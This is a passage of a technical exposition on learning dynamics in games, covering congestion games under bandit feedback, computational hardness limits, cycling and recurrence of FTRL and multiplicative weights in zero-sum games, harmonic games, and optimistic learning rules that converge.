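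All these rates assume that players learn the payoff of every action, but a driver usually learns only about the roads on the route they took. The number of routes can grow exponentially with the number of roads, so a rule that has to explore each route separately takes too long.

Panageas, Skoulakis and colleagues (2023) solve this in *Semi Bandit Dynamics in Congestion Games* by having each driver keep a probability for each road instead of each route. In every round, the driver converts these probabilities into a lottery over at most *m* + 1 routes, where *m* is the number of roads, and draws one. The driver then divides each observed delay by the probability of using that road, as in exponential weights with bandit feedback, and takes a projected gradient step. Every usable road keeps a small minimum probability. With *n* drivers, the rule reaches an ε-equilibrium within on the order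 of *n*^6.5 *m*⁷/ε⁵ rounds. The bound applies to the drivers' possible gains from switching routes, averaged over all rounds, so a round picked at random is probably close to equilibrium, but the last one need not be. A driver who uses the rule also has vanishing regret whatever the others do.

Drivers may learn only the total delay of their trip. *Polynomial Convergence of Bandit No-Regret Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Dadi, Panageas and colleagues, 2024) handles this case with a small set of routes whose delays determine those of all the others. Its learning rule still needs only on the order of 1/ε⁵ rounds, times a polynomial in the numbers of drivers and roads. The power of the number of roads is 9 in the paper's text but 13 in its table.

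*Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis, 2026) gives a guarantee for the last round in games where all players have the same routes available and every delay strictly increases with traffic. Players see how many others used each of their roads. From any start, the most that any player could gain by deviating falls in expectation like *t*^{−1/3}, so it drops below ε after on the order of 1/ε³ rounds.

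Michou and colleagues' method removes the saddle in the potential by adding a penalty for disagreement. In the earlier example, each of two drivers has a delay of ½ alone on a road and 1 when sharing it. If their probabilities of going north are ½ + *s* and ½ + *t*, the potential is a constant plus *st*, which falls when one probability rises above ½ and the other drops below it. The penalty is (ρ/2)(*s* − *t*)². With ρ = 1, the sum is a constant plus ½(*s*² + *t*²), a bowl whose lowest point is the mixed equilibrium. Neither driver sees the other's strategy, but each can estimate the penalty's slope from the traffic on the road they take.

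This fast convergence has two drawbacks. It takes the drivers to the mixed equilibrium, where each driver's average delay is ¾. From almost every starting point, ordinary learning rules lead the drivers to separate roads, where the average delay is only ½. The drivers also have to follow a modified payoff instead of their own.

### Limits on every rule

Some limits on speed come from the games themselves. Michou and colleagues recall that finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete, and so are some approximate versions of the problem. The class PLS contains problems that ask for a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves. A problem is complete for the class if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

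A learning rule is also an algorithm, since one computer can simulate all the players. If some rule with polynomial-time updates reached a pure equilibrium of every congestion game in polynomially many rounds, simulating it would solve every problem in PLS in polynomial time, which most researchers consider impossible. So a rule that reliably ends at pure equilibria, as MWU does from almost every starting point when costs are random, presumably takes a very long time in some games. This limit concerns the worst case, and an algorithm can find a pure equilibrium in polynomial time in some classes of games, such as networks where all drivers share a start and a destination.

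Allowing players to randomize does not remove the difficulty. Babichenko and Rubinstein proved that finding a mixed equilibrium of a congestion game is complete for CLS, a class within PLS that includes finding a stationary point of a smooth function. The problem is hard when we ask for many digits of accuracy. A rule that needs 1/ε² rounds to reach error ε needs 4ᵏ rounds to reach error 2^{−*k*}. Unless every problem in CLS can be solved in polynomial time, no rule with quick updates can reach that error in a number of rounds polynomial in *k* and the size of the game. Gradient methods can reach an error of one percent in polynomially many rounds.

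The lower bound for FTRL is different because it doesn't depend on an unproven assumption that certain problems are hard, and it applies even at modest accuracy, where gradient ascent succeeds. The spiral games are also easy to solve if the payoffs are known. In the eight-action game where fictitious play needs over 100 billion rounds, comparing 64 numbers is enough to find the equilibrium.

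## Why does the same rule cycle in zero-sum games?

The replicator equations for the coordination game and for matching pennies look almost alike. In both games, a player's probability moves at a speed that depends on how far the other player's probability is from equilibrium. In matching pennies, though, one of the two equations has a minus sign:

$$\dot x=x(1-x)(4y-2),\qquad \dot y=-y(1-y)(4x-2).$$

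The matcher moves towards the side the other player favours, while the other player moves away from the side the matcher favours. Because they respond in opposite ways, play circles instead of settling.

### Closed curves in matching pennies

The logarithm of *x*(1 − *x*) changes at the rate (1 − 2*x*)(4*y* − 2), which equals −2(2*x* − 1)(2*y* − 1). The logarithm of *y*(1 − *y*) changes at the rate +2(2*x* − 1)(2*y* − 1). The two rates cancel, so the product

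$$P=x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$$

stays constant along every path. It is 1/16 at the equilibrium, where both probabilities are ½, and 0 on the edges of the square of strategies. Each value in between belongs to one closed curve around the equilibrium. There is no rest point on such a curve, so play runs all the way round, returns exactly to its starting point and repeats the lap forever.

If *x* = ½ + *u* and *y* = ½ + *v* for small *u* and *v*, the equations reduce to *u̇* = *v* and *v̇* = −*u*. The path is then almost a circle, and a lap takes about 2π units of time. Wider laps take longer because the replicator dynamics change small probabilities slowly.

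| Largest *x* on the curve | *P* | Time for one lap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.0600 | 6.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.0225 | 7.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.0025 | 12.1 |
| 0.999 | 0.00025 | 16.6 |

Flokas and colleagues point out that a small disturbance moves play from one of these cycles onto a neighbouring curve, where it stays. These cycles therefore do not attract nearby play, whereas those that large steps cause in congestion games can attract play from almost every starting point.

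### The general theorem

Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that in every two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, almost every path of continuous-time FTRL returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, whichever regularizers the players use. This property is called Poincaré recurrence.

**Volume.** The proof looks at leads instead of strategies. A lead is the difference between an action's score and the score of a fixed benchmark action of the same player. Leads determine the strategy, because adding the same number to all of a player's scores changes nothing. Under MWU in matching pennies, the leads are the log-odds *r* = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)) and *s* = ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)), which follow

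$$\dot r=4y-2,\qquad \dot s=2-4x.$$

The speed of *r* depends only on *s*, and the speed of *s* only on *r*. In the plane of *r* and *s*, the matcher's learning slides each horizontal row of a cloud of starting points sideways as a block, and the other player's learning slides each vertical column up or down. Sliding changes the cloud's shape but not its area. More generally, by Liouville's formula, the volume of a cloud changes at a rate equal to the integral of the divergence, which is the sum of the derivatives of each lead's speed with respect to that lead. A player's payoff vector does not depend on that player's own strategy, so every term in the sum is zero and the volume stays constant.

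**A constant of motion.** Constant volume alone does not keep play from running off to infinity. For that, the proof uses an interior equilibrium *x*\* and the function

$$G(y)=\sum_i\big[h_i^*(y_i)-\langle y_i,x_i^*\rangle\big].$$

For the entropy regularizer, *G* equals −ΣᵢΣₐ *x*\*ᵢₐ ln *x*ᵢₐ, which is the relative entropy that Panageas and Piliouras used in potential games, plus a constant. In matching pennies it is −½ ln *P*. The gradient of *h*ᵢ\* is player *i*'s strategy, so

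$$\dot G=\sum_i\langle v_i(x),x_i-x_i^*\rangle=\sum_i\big[u_i(x)-u_i(x_i^*,x_{-i})\big].$$

Each player contributes to the rate of change of *G* the difference between their current payoff and what their equilibrium strategy would earn against the other player's current play. The current payoffs *u*ᵢ(*x*) add to zero. If the first player uses *x*₁\*, all of the second player's actions pay the same, so the first player earns the value of the game whatever the second does. The second player's equilibrium strategy likewise earns minus the value. These two equilibrium payoffs also add to zero, so *G* never changes.

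**Bounded leads.** Suppose that action *a* has player *i*'s highest score. The maximum *h*ᵢ\* is at least as large as what the player would get by putting all probability on *a*, which gives

$$h_i^*(y_i)-\langle y_i,x_i^*\rangle\ \ge\ \sum_b x_{i,b}^*\,(y_{i,a}-y_{i,b})-\max h_i .$$

Since the equilibrium is interior, every weight *x*\*ᵢᵦ is positive. If the score of any action fell far enough behind, the right side would exceed the fixed value of *G*, so all leads stay bounded.

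Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that a flow that preserves volume and stays in a bounded region must be recurrent. For any small ball of starting points, let *N* be the set of points in it that never return to the ball at any whole-number time from 1 onward. The images of *N* at these times cannot overlap. If the images at times 3 and 5 shared a point, we could trace it back three units of time and find a point of *N* that had returned after two. All the images have the same volume, and infinitely many of them fit in a bounded region without overlapping, so that volume must be zero. Almost every point of the ball therefore returns to it. The strategies depend continuously on the leads, so they return too.

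The log-odds in matching pennies satisfy the same type of equations as the position and momentum of a frictionless pendulum, with the conserved quantity *G* in the role of energy. *Hamiltonian of polymatrix zero-sum games* (2025) develops this analogy for networks of players and derives the conserved quantity from a symmetry, as physicists do.

### More players, and recurrence without repetition

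Matching pennies has two leads, so fixing the value of *G* leaves a curve. With more leads it leaves a higher-dimensional surface, and play need not repeat itself exactly. Suppose two separate pairs play matching pennies, one on the curve that reaches 0.6 and the other on the curve that reaches 0.9. When the first pair finishes its fifth lap, the second is 0.19 units of time short of finishing its fourth. When the first finishes its 44th, the second is only about 0.05 short of finishing its 35th. If the ratio of the two lap times is irrational, the four players never all return to their starting strategies at once, though they come as close as we like.

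Mertikopoulos and colleagues extend the theorem to networks in which each pair of neighbours plays a zero-sum game and each player uses the same strategy against every neighbour. If the network has an interior equilibrium, all of a player's actions have the same payoff there, so only deviations from the equilibrium affect *G*, and their effects cancel along each link.

Suppose three players each show one coin. The first wants to match the second, the second wants to match the third, and the third wants to match the first. In each pair, the other player wants the coins to differ. Any profile in which all three show heads with the same probability is an equilibrium, so the equilibria form a line. Under the replicator dynamics, each equilibrium gives a constant of motion, and comparing these constants shows that the sum of the three players' log-odds of heads is also constant. Play therefore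 circles the line on a closed curve.

Play also cycles when the players measure payoffs in different units. If the matcher's payoffs are ten times larger, *x* changes ten times faster and the curves change shape, but *x*(1 − *x*)[*y*(1 − *y*)]¹⁰ stays constant along each curve.

### When no equilibrium uses every action

Suppose the matcher in matching pennies has a third action, which always loses ½ to the other player. The equilibrium is unchanged and leaves this action unused. Let *x*₃ be its probability. Under the replicator dynamics, the ratio of *x*₃ to the geometric mean of the probabilities of heads and tails shrinks in proportion to *e*^{−*t*/2}. After 20 units of time it has fallen by a factor of about 22,000. *G* falls at the rate *x*₃/2, so it levels off as *x*₃ vanishes, and play approaches the cycles of ordinary matching pennies.

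Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that, with strongly convex regularizers, play in any two-player zero-sum game approaches the face of the strategy space that contains exactly the actions used in some equilibrium. Play then keeps moving within that face, unless the only equilibrium is pure, in which case the face is a single point and play converges to it.

As Engel and Piliouras (2023) recall in *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games*, almost every zero-sum game has a single equilibrium, so whether the rule cycles depends on whether that equilibrium is pure. If we draw the payoffs independently from a continuous distribution, the probability that it is pure is 2/3 when each player has two actions, but only about 1 in 9,000 when each has ten. Large random zero-sum games therefore almost always cycle.

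### The same ingredients in the coordination game

Flokas and colleagues showed that the volume argument holds in every finite game, including potential games. In the coordination game, a cloud of starting points can therefore keep its area in log-odds while every path in it converges to (A, A), because (A, A) lies infinitely far away in log-odds. As play approaches (A, A), both players' log-odds of A grow at a rate close to 2, and the cloud moves with almost no change in shape. When both log-odds have grown by 4, the probabilities of B have shrunk by a factor of about 55, and the cloud's area in the space of strategies has shrunk by a factor of about 3,000.

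The coordination game even has a constant of motion. To compare it with the one in matching pennies, split *G* into one part for each player. In the coordination game, with the mixed equilibrium as *x*\*,

$$G_1=-\tfrac13\ln x-\tfrac23\ln(1-x),\qquad G_2=-\tfrac13\ln y-\tfrac23\ln(1-y).$$

Each part measures how far that player's strategy is from the mixed equilibrium. It grows at a rate equal to the player's payoff minus what the equilibrium strategy would earn. In matching pennies, one player's excess is the other's shortfall, so *G*₁ and *G*₂ change at opposite rates and their sum is constant. In the coordination game, both change at the rate φ − 2/3, where φ is the potential and 2/3 is its value at the mixed equilibrium. Their difference is therefore constant, and so is the ratio *x*(1 − *x*)²/(*y*(1 − *y*)²).

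*G*₁ and *G*₂ both become infinite at the edges of the square. If their sum is constant, neither can become large, so the level sets of the sum are closed curves. If only their difference is constant, both can grow without limit together. The level sets of the difference look like hyperbolas near the mixed equilibrium and run to the corners of the square farther out.

The potential determines which way play moves along these open curves. Once φ exceeds 2/3, both *G*₁ and *G*₂ grow at an increasing rate, so play must reach a corner. In matching pennies, play returns to the same point after every lap, so no function can keep rising along its path.

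Fewer games have a constant of motion than have constant volume. Every game with two players and two actions each has a constant of motion, because how fast each lead changes depends only on the other lead. Legacci and colleagues note that only special classes of larger games have one.

### Discrete rounds spiral outwards

Discrete rounds break the conservation of *G* because players take a straight step along the closed curve's tangent instead of following the curve, as they do in continuous time. The curves are convex in terms of the leads, so each step ends outside the curve it started on.

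The table continues the earlier matching pennies example, with MWU at step size 1. The last column gives the largest *x* on the closed curve through the current point, which shows how wide the spiral has become.

| Round | *x* | *y* | *P* | Largest *x* on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.0600 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.321 | 0.308 | 0.0464 | 0.754 |
| 6 | 0.366 | 0.926 | 0.0160 | 0.931 |
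| 9 | 0.989 | 0.552 | 0.0027 | 0.989 |
| 12 | 0.803 | 0.004 | 0.0006 | 0.998 |

Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that in zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, the relative entropy from equilibrium to current play never falls under MWU. Their results extend to other regularizers, to networks and to step sizes that decrease over time. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, bounds the size of the increase from above and below. For small steps it is about

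$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_i \mathrm{Var}_i,$$

where Varᵢ is the variance of player *i*'s payoff across the actions in their own mixed strategy. The same variances give the speed at which the replicator dynamics climb a potential. In a zero-sum game the first-order gains cancel, and what is left over pushes play outwards.

A smaller step size slows the spiral but does not stop it. Near the equilibrium in matching pennies, each round multiplies the distance from it by √(1 + η²), and each lap multiplies it by about *e*^{πη}. The distance grows by 37 percent per lap when η is 0.1 and by 3 percent when η is 0.01. If players give the payoffs of round *t* a shrinking weight η*ₜ*, the total outward push is roughly proportional to the sum of the η*ₜ*². With weights 1/√*t*, this sum grows without limit and the spiral keeps widening. With weights 1/*t*, the sum is finite, so the spiral stops widening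 and play approaches one of the closed curves.

Cheung proves that with a constant step size of at most ¼, play that starts away from equilibrium converges to the boundary of the strategy space. In a two-player game with a single, interior equilibrium, at least two probabilities keep coming arbitrarily close to zero and recovering, infinitely often. If an action stayed negligible forever, the players would in effect be playing a smaller game with a different value, and their average payoffs would not match the original game's value. In matching pennies, this recurrence result applies to step sizes below 1/7, and the recovering probabilities climb above 1/7 each time.

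Discrete steps also change volume. In the plane of log-odds, one round of MWU multiplies small areas by

$$1+16\eta^2P\ \text{ in matching pennies},\qquad 1-9\eta^2P\ \text{ in the coordination game}.$$

Cheung and Piliouras (2020), in *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism*, prove that MWU expands volume in zero-sum games and contracts it in coordination games, under mild conditions on the payoffs. The expansion is exponential while play stays away from the boundary. Starting points that differ very slightly soon lead to quite different play, so rounding errors in a simulation also grow. From some starting points arbitrarily close to the equilibrium, each player eventually puts nearly all their probability on a single action.

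Players who see only outcomes move away from the equilibrium even if they start on it. Each outcome moves their leads up or down at random, as it does for the two drivers who start at a saddle. Because *G* is convex, random steps raise it on average. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025) proves that when FTRL runs in continuous time with random noise, the expected value of *G* grows without limit and play drifts towards the boundary.

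Engel and Piliouras find that under a noisy version of the replicator dynamics, the players spend almost all their time close to pure profiles in the long run, however weak the noise. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds the same concentration under MWU when players sample their actions.

### How low regret fits with never settling

In continuous time, each player's total regret stays below a constant, and average play converges to equilibrium. Both can hold while play cycles forever because, in matching pennies, they follow from the leads staying bounded. The matcher's lead for heads changes at the rate 4*y* − 2. After a complete lap the lead is back where it started, so *y* has averaged ½. The same holds for *x*. The logarithm of *x*(1 − *x*) also returns to its starting value, and since it changes at −2 times the matcher's payoff, that payoff has averaged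 0. A player who had shown the same side throughout would also have averaged 0, so neither player has any regret at the end of a lap.

At other times, since the payoffs add to zero, the two players' regrets sum to

$$\mathrm{Reg}_1+\mathrm{Reg}_2=\frac{|r(t)-r(0)|+|s(t)-s(0)|}{2}.$$

The closed curve limits both leads, so it limits total regret too.

In discrete rounds the sum is the same, divided by η. The spiral makes the leads grow, and with them the players' combined regret. The standard bound for a constant step size allows average regret to remain of order η forever. Identical drivers who overreact on two equal roads do have such regret, but in zero-sum games the spiral turns out to be less harmful.

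*Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) studies Euclidean FTRL with a fixed step size in games with two actions per player and a unique interior equilibrium. It proves that total regret grows no faster than √*T*, so average regret vanishes and average play converges to the exact equilibrium. After finitely many rounds, at least one player is always playing a pure strategy. Each lap raises *G* by roughly a constant amount, and the length of a lap is proportional to *G*. The number of rounds therefore grows like the square of the number of laps, while regret grows in proportion to the number of laps, which gives the √*T* bound.

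One of their examples can be followed by hand. Both players in matching pennies use step size 1 and start with a lead of 1 for heads, and neither ever randomizes. Both show heads for one round. The mismatcher then switches to tails, and the two differ for two rounds until the matcher follows. Both show tails for three rounds. The mismatcher then returns to heads, and the two differ for four rounds until the matcher follows and both show heads for five. Each run is one round longer than the last.

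| Runs | Rounds | Each player's total regret | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 40 | 820 | 20 | 0.024 |
| 400 | 80,200 | 200 | 0.0025 |

After 40 runs, or 820 rounds, the other player has shown heads in exactly half the rounds and the matcher in 47.6 percent. These frequencies are close to the equilibrium, but the players have played a pure profile in every round, and each run at one profile lasts longer than the one before.

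## Which games are the true opposite of potential games?

Play cycles in some zero-sum games, such as matching pennies, but other zero-sum games are also potential games. Suppose two archers each choose between a short bow, with which they average 5 points, and a long bow, with which they average 8. The lower scorer pays the other a dollar for every point of difference, so whatever one wins, the other loses. The sum of their average scores is an exact potential, because when one archer changes bows, the sum changes by as much as that archer's average payoff. Both learn to use the long bow, and play settles there.

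A two-player zero-sum game has an exact potential only if the first player's payoff has the form *f*(*a*) − *g*(*b*), as the archers' payoffs do. The potential is then *f*(*a*) + *g*(*b*). Other zero-sum games fail the four-step test. The two players always gain equal amounts over the four steps, so the total is zero only if each player's gains cancel, which requires that a player's gain from switching not depend on what the other player does.

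With more than two players, the zero-sum condition doesn't rule out any kind of interaction. *No-Regret Learning in Harmonic Games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2024) points out that adding a fictitious player makes any game zero-sum. In the coordination game, this player could be a sponsor who makes no decisions and pays the other two whatever they earn. The payoffs then sum to zero, but the two players still end up at (A, A) or (B, B).

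### A game as a flow

In *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010), Candogan, Menache and colleagues found a better opposite by drawing a game as a network. Each node is a pure profile, and a link joins two profiles that differ in only one player's action. The flow along the link is that player's gain from switching. A game has an exact potential if we can give every node a height so that the flow along each link equals the change in height.

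The network version of the Helmholtz theorem splits any flow into a part that follows differences in height, a part that circulates around triangles, and a part that circulates only around longer loops. In a game, the corners of a triangle are three actions of the same player. That player's gains around the triangle cancel because they are differences between three payoffs, so no game has any circulation around triangles. Every finite game is therefore the sum of a potential game and what Candogan and colleagues call a harmonic game, whose flow circulates only around longer loops. The split is unique except for payoffs that players cannot influence, which do not appear in the flow.

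In a harmonic game as much flows out of each node as flows in. The gains from all unilateral deviations therefore sum to zero at every pure profile *a*:

$$\sum_i\sum_{b}\big[u_i(b,a_{-i})-u_i(a)\big]=0.$$

We find the potential part of a game by least squares, choosing a height for each node so that the differences in height fit the gains as closely as possible. This fit has the same net outflow as the game at every node, so the remainder has zero net outflow everywhere.

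One of Candogan and colleagues' examples has three drivers and two roads. One driver, the loner, loses 2 for each other driver on the same road. The other two don't care where the loner goes, but when those two share a road, one loses 1 and the other gains 1. The decomposition splits the loner's loss in half. In the potential part, the loner and another driver each lose 1 by sharing a road. In the harmonic part, the loner loses 1 and the other driver gains 1. Together, the parts give the loner a loss of 2 and the other driver no change. The interaction between the other two drivers is entirely in the harmonic part.

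### Adding conflict to the coordination game

We can see how the two parts interact by adding λ times matching pennies to the coordination game, with A as heads and the first player as the matcher. The table shows each player's gain from switching at each pure profile.

| Profile | First player's gain | Second player's gain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | −2 − 2λ | 2λ − 2 | −4 |
| (A, B) | 1 + 2λ | 2 − 2λ | 3 |
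| (B, B) | −1 − 2λ | 2λ − 1 | −2 |
| (B, A) | 2 + 2λ | 1 − 2λ | 3 |

The terms with λ cancel in the last column because matching pennies is harmonic, so the coordination game is the potential part for every λ.

At (A, B) and (B, A) the first player always gains by switching, so neither is an equilibrium. (B, B) is an equilibrium as long as λ is at most 1/2, and (A, A) as long as λ is at most 1. Under the replicator dynamics, the players' log-odds of A change at the rates

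$$\dot r=(3+4\lambda)\,y-(1+2\lambda),\qquad \dot s=(3-4\lambda)\,x-(1-2\lambda).$$

| λ | Pure equilibria | Equilibrium with both players mixing (*x*, *y*) | Replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (A, A) and (B, B) | (0.333, 0.333) | reach a pure equilibrium from almost every start |
| 0.25 | (A, A) and (B, B) | (0.25, 0.375) | reach a pure equilibrium from almost every start |
| 0.75 | (A, A) | none | reach (A, A) from every interior start |
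| 2 | none | (0.6, 0.455) | circle the mixed equilibrium |

When λ is between 1/2 and 1, the second player earns more from A whatever the first player does. The second player therefore learns A, and the first player, who wants to match, follows. When λ is above 1, the second player prefers B once the first player is likely enough to choose A, and the players chase each other. At λ = 2 the rates are 11*y* − 5 and 3 − 5*x*, and the product

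$$x^3(1-x)^2\,y^5(1-y)^6$$

stays constant, so play moves along closed curves. The potential part has not shrunk, but it no longer pulls play towards any profile.

### Harmonic games with weights

At λ = 2, the game is a zero-sum game in different units. Multiplying the first player's payoffs by 5 and the second player's by 11, then subtracting suitable amounts that depend only on the other player's action, doesn't change how either player ranks their own strategies. The first player then earns 12 at (A, A), 15 at (B, B), −10 at (A, B) and −18 at (B, A), and the second player earns the negative of each amount. The decomposition by Candogan and colleagues still includes a coordination game, because it compares the two players' gains in their original units.

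Its definition of harmonic games is also sensitive to duplicate actions. If the matcher can show heads with either the left or the right hand, matching pennies stops being harmonic. When the matcher shows tails and the other player shows heads, the matcher has two ways to switch to heads, each gaining 2, and the other player loses 2 by switching to tails. The gains and losses then sum to 2 instead of 0.

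Joseph Abdou and co-authors removed both problems by giving each action *b* of each player *i* a positive weight μᵢᵦ. A game is harmonic if there are weights for which

$$\sum_i\sum_b \mu_{i,b}\,\big[u_i(b,a_{-i})-u_i(a)\big]=0$$

at every pure profile *a*. Games that meet the condition with equal weights are now called uniform harmonic games. In matching pennies with two hands, a weight of 1/2 for each hand and 1 for every other action restores the balance. At λ = 2 in our family, the weights are 3 and 2 for the first player's A and B, and 5 and 6 for the second player's. At (A, A) the first player would lose 6 by switching to B, which has weight 2, and the second would gain 2 by switching to B, which has weight 6. The weighted sum is −12 + 12 = 0.

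For any choice of weights, every finite game splits into a potential part and a part that is harmonic with those weights, so how much of a game counts as potential depends on the weights. The relative size of the two parts measures how close the game is to a potential game. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) uses such a measure with equal weights.

Harmonic games are the opposite of potential games in that improving moves never end once they begin. After a profitable switch, the player who made it would lose by switching back. The weighted gains from all players' possible switches sum to zero at the new profile, so some player must be able to gain by switching. A pure equilibrium can exist only where every player is indifferent among all their actions.

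The only games that are both harmonic and potential games are those in which no player's own choice affects their payoff. Suppose a harmonic game had a potential. At the profile where the potential is highest, nobody could gain by switching, so nobody could lose either, since the weighted gains sum to zero. All the neighbouring profiles would then have the same potential, and repeating the argument from each of them shows that the potential would be the same everywhere.

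A game can have an endless cycle of improving moves without being harmonic. In another example from Candogan and colleagues, three players each choose one of two actions, and each wants to differ from the next player in a circle. If all three choose the same action, each would gain by switching alone, and no positive weights can make three gains cancel. Under the replicator dynamics, play near the mixed equilibrium spirals away from it even in continuous time.

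Legacci and Mertikopoulos's group also restate the definition for mixed strategies. Let *m*ᵢ be the sum of player *i*'s weights, and let *q*ᵢ be the mixed strategy that results from dividing the weights by *m*ᵢ. The game is harmonic if and only if, for every profile *x*,

$$\sum_i m_i\,\big[u_i(x)-u_i(q_i,x_{-i})\big]=0.$$

If everyone except player *i* uses *q*, all the other terms are zero. Player *i* then gets the same payoff from every strategy, so *q* is a Nash equilibrium. In a uniform harmonic game, *q* is the profile in which everyone chooses uniformly at random.

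The same equation shows that every harmonic game becomes zero-sum if we subtract *u*ᵢ(*q*ᵢ, *x*₋ᵢ), which player *i* cannot influence, from each player *i*'s payoff and multiply the result by *m*ᵢ. Conversely, a two-player zero-sum game is harmonic if it has an interior equilibrium, whose probabilities then serve as the weights. The archers' game has only a pure equilibrium, so it isn't harmonic.

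### Why play returns in harmonic games

In their work on the geometric decomposition, Legacci and colleagues proved that the replicator dynamics are Poincaré recurrent in every uniform harmonic game. They looked for games whose learning dynamics are incompressible, meaning that a cloud of starting points keeps its volume as it moves. They measured volume with the Shahshahani metric because volume in terms of log-odds stays constant in every finite game, so it cannot single out particular games.

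The Shahshahani volume of a small cloud is its log-odds volume times the square root of the product of all the players' action probabilities. The replicator equation then gives the rate at which the logarithm of the cloud's Shahshahani volume changes:

$$\frac12\sum_i\sum_b\big[u_i(b,x_{-i})-u_i(x)\big].$$

This rate is half the sum of the players' gains from all unilateral deviations. In our family of games, it is −2 near (A, A), −1 near (B, B) and 3/2 near the other two profiles, for every λ. The rate is zero everywhere exactly when the game is uniform harmonic, so the incompressible games and the uniform harmonic games are the same.

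When the rate is zero, the product of all the players' probabilities stays constant too. In matching pennies, this product is *x*(1 − *x*)*y*(1 − *y*), which defines the closed curves. Because the product is constant along each path, no path can approach the boundary, where the product is zero, so the recurrence argument for zero-sum games applies.

This link between volume and harmonic games holds for the replicator dynamics but not for other regularizers. Legacci and Mertikopoulos's group later proved recurrence for continuous-time FTRL with any strongly convex regularizer in every harmonic game, including those with unequal weights. They used the function *G* from the proof for zero-sum games, with *q* as the equilibrium and each player's part multiplied by *m*ᵢ. The rate of change of *G* is the left side of the equation for mixed strategies, which is zero, so *G* stays constant. With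 the entropy regularizer, this means that the product of all the probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, stays constant, as in the example with λ = 2.

### Looking one step ahead

With the Euclidean regularizer, each round of plain FTRL in matching pennies multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + 4η² until play reaches the boundary, and the players end up in an endless cycle of best replies. Legacci and colleagues study a small change to the rule that reverses the spiral. In each round the players

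1. take a trial step, using the payoffs of their current strategies, and
2. return to the scores they had before the trial and update them with the payoffs of the trial strategies.

Suppose the players in matching pennies use step size 1/4 and start at *x* = 0.6 and *y* = 0.5. Against *y* = 0.5, heads and tails pay the matcher the same, so the matcher's trial strategy stays at 0.6, while the other player's falls to 0.45. Against 0.45, tails pays the matcher more than heads, so in the actual update *x* falls to 0.575 and *y* falls to 0.45. The matcher reacts to the other player's move in the same round, whereas plain FTRL would have left *x* at 0.6 and reacted one round later.

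A third rule, the implicit step, helps explain why this works. It updates the scores with the payoffs of the strategies that the update itself produces. Players cannot follow this rule directly, because they would have to know which strategies everyone will be using after the round.

| Rule, with step size 1/4 | Payoffs it uses | Squared distance multiplied by | Distance after 10 rounds, from 0.1 |
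|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FTRL | current strategies | 1.25 | 0.305 |
| Extrapolated FTRL | trial strategies | 0.8125 | 0.035 |
| Implicit FTRL | next strategies | 0.8 | 0.033 |

A plain step moves play outwards because it follows the tangent at its starting point. An implicit step follows the direction of motion at its end point, so its starting point lies on the tangent to the closed curve through its end point. The end point must therefore be on a smaller curve. An extrapolated step uses trial strategies that approximate the strategies after the round, so it does almost as well as an implicit step, but the trial step only helps if it isn't too long. Here each round multiplies the squared distance by 1 − 4η² + 16η⁴, which is below 1 only if η is below 1/2.

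Optimistic FTRL avoids the second payoff evaluation. It uses the latest payoff vector as a forecast of the next one, so it counts that vector twice when choosing a strategy. One round later, the actual payoffs replace the forecast.

Legacci and colleagues prove that both versions converge to the set of Nash equilibria in every harmonic game if the step sizes are small enough. Each player's total regret also stays below a constant, however long the game lasts. For MWU in matching pennies, their conditions allow step sizes up to 1/8, and at 1/8 the bound is 16 ln 2, or about 11.

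Zhou, Dong and Wang (2025), in *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest*, explain convergence through regret and cover more games. In a harmonic game, the sum of the players' regrets, weighted by the *m*ᵢ, is never negative. This is because each player's regret is at least what they would have gained by always playing *q*ᵢ, and the weighted sum of those gains is zero. Two-player zero-sum games also have this property, even when their equilibria are pure, so the result includes the archers. The coordination game doesn't have it, because two players who alternate between (A, A) and (B, B) both have negative regret.

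For optimistic rules, the weighted sum of regrets is also at most a constant minus a multiple of the sum of the squared step lengths. Since the weighted sum of regrets cannot be negative, the sum of the squared step lengths must be finite. In potential games, the upper bound on the potential also makes this sum finite. Zhou and colleagues prove that optimistic mirror descent with a smooth regularizer reaches an ε-equilibrium in O(1/ε²) rounds. Play converges to a single equilibrium if the equilibria are isolated, and it still converges if players sometimes depart from the rule, as long as the departures add up to a finite total.

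### How fast, and to which equilibrium

Legacci and colleagues conjectured that convergence in harmonic games is linear, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. In October 2026 Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, proved this for optimistic and extrapolated FTRL with regularizers like entropy that are infinitely steep at the boundary. With entropy, the error is the relative entropy *D* between the limit and current play, and it satisfies

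$$D_{t+1}\ \le\ 2\kappa\,D_0\,e^{-\gamma\eta^2 t},$$

where κ is the largest *m*ᵢ divided by the smallest. The positive constant γ depends on the game, the regularizer and the starting point. The proof needs a regularity condition on the equilibria that play can reach, which always holds in networks where each player's payoff is a sum over separate games with their neighbours. It also needs very small steps, with η at most 1/880.

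The theorem also shows that, among the equilibria that can serve as *q* for the given *m*ᵢ, the players reach the one closest to their starting point in relative entropy, with each player's part weighted by *m*ᵢ. In the earlier example, where three players each play matching pennies with the other two, all three show heads with the same probability at every equilibrium. If they start with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, optimistic MWU with small steps takes all three to 0.675, where their log-odds equal the average of the starting log-odds.

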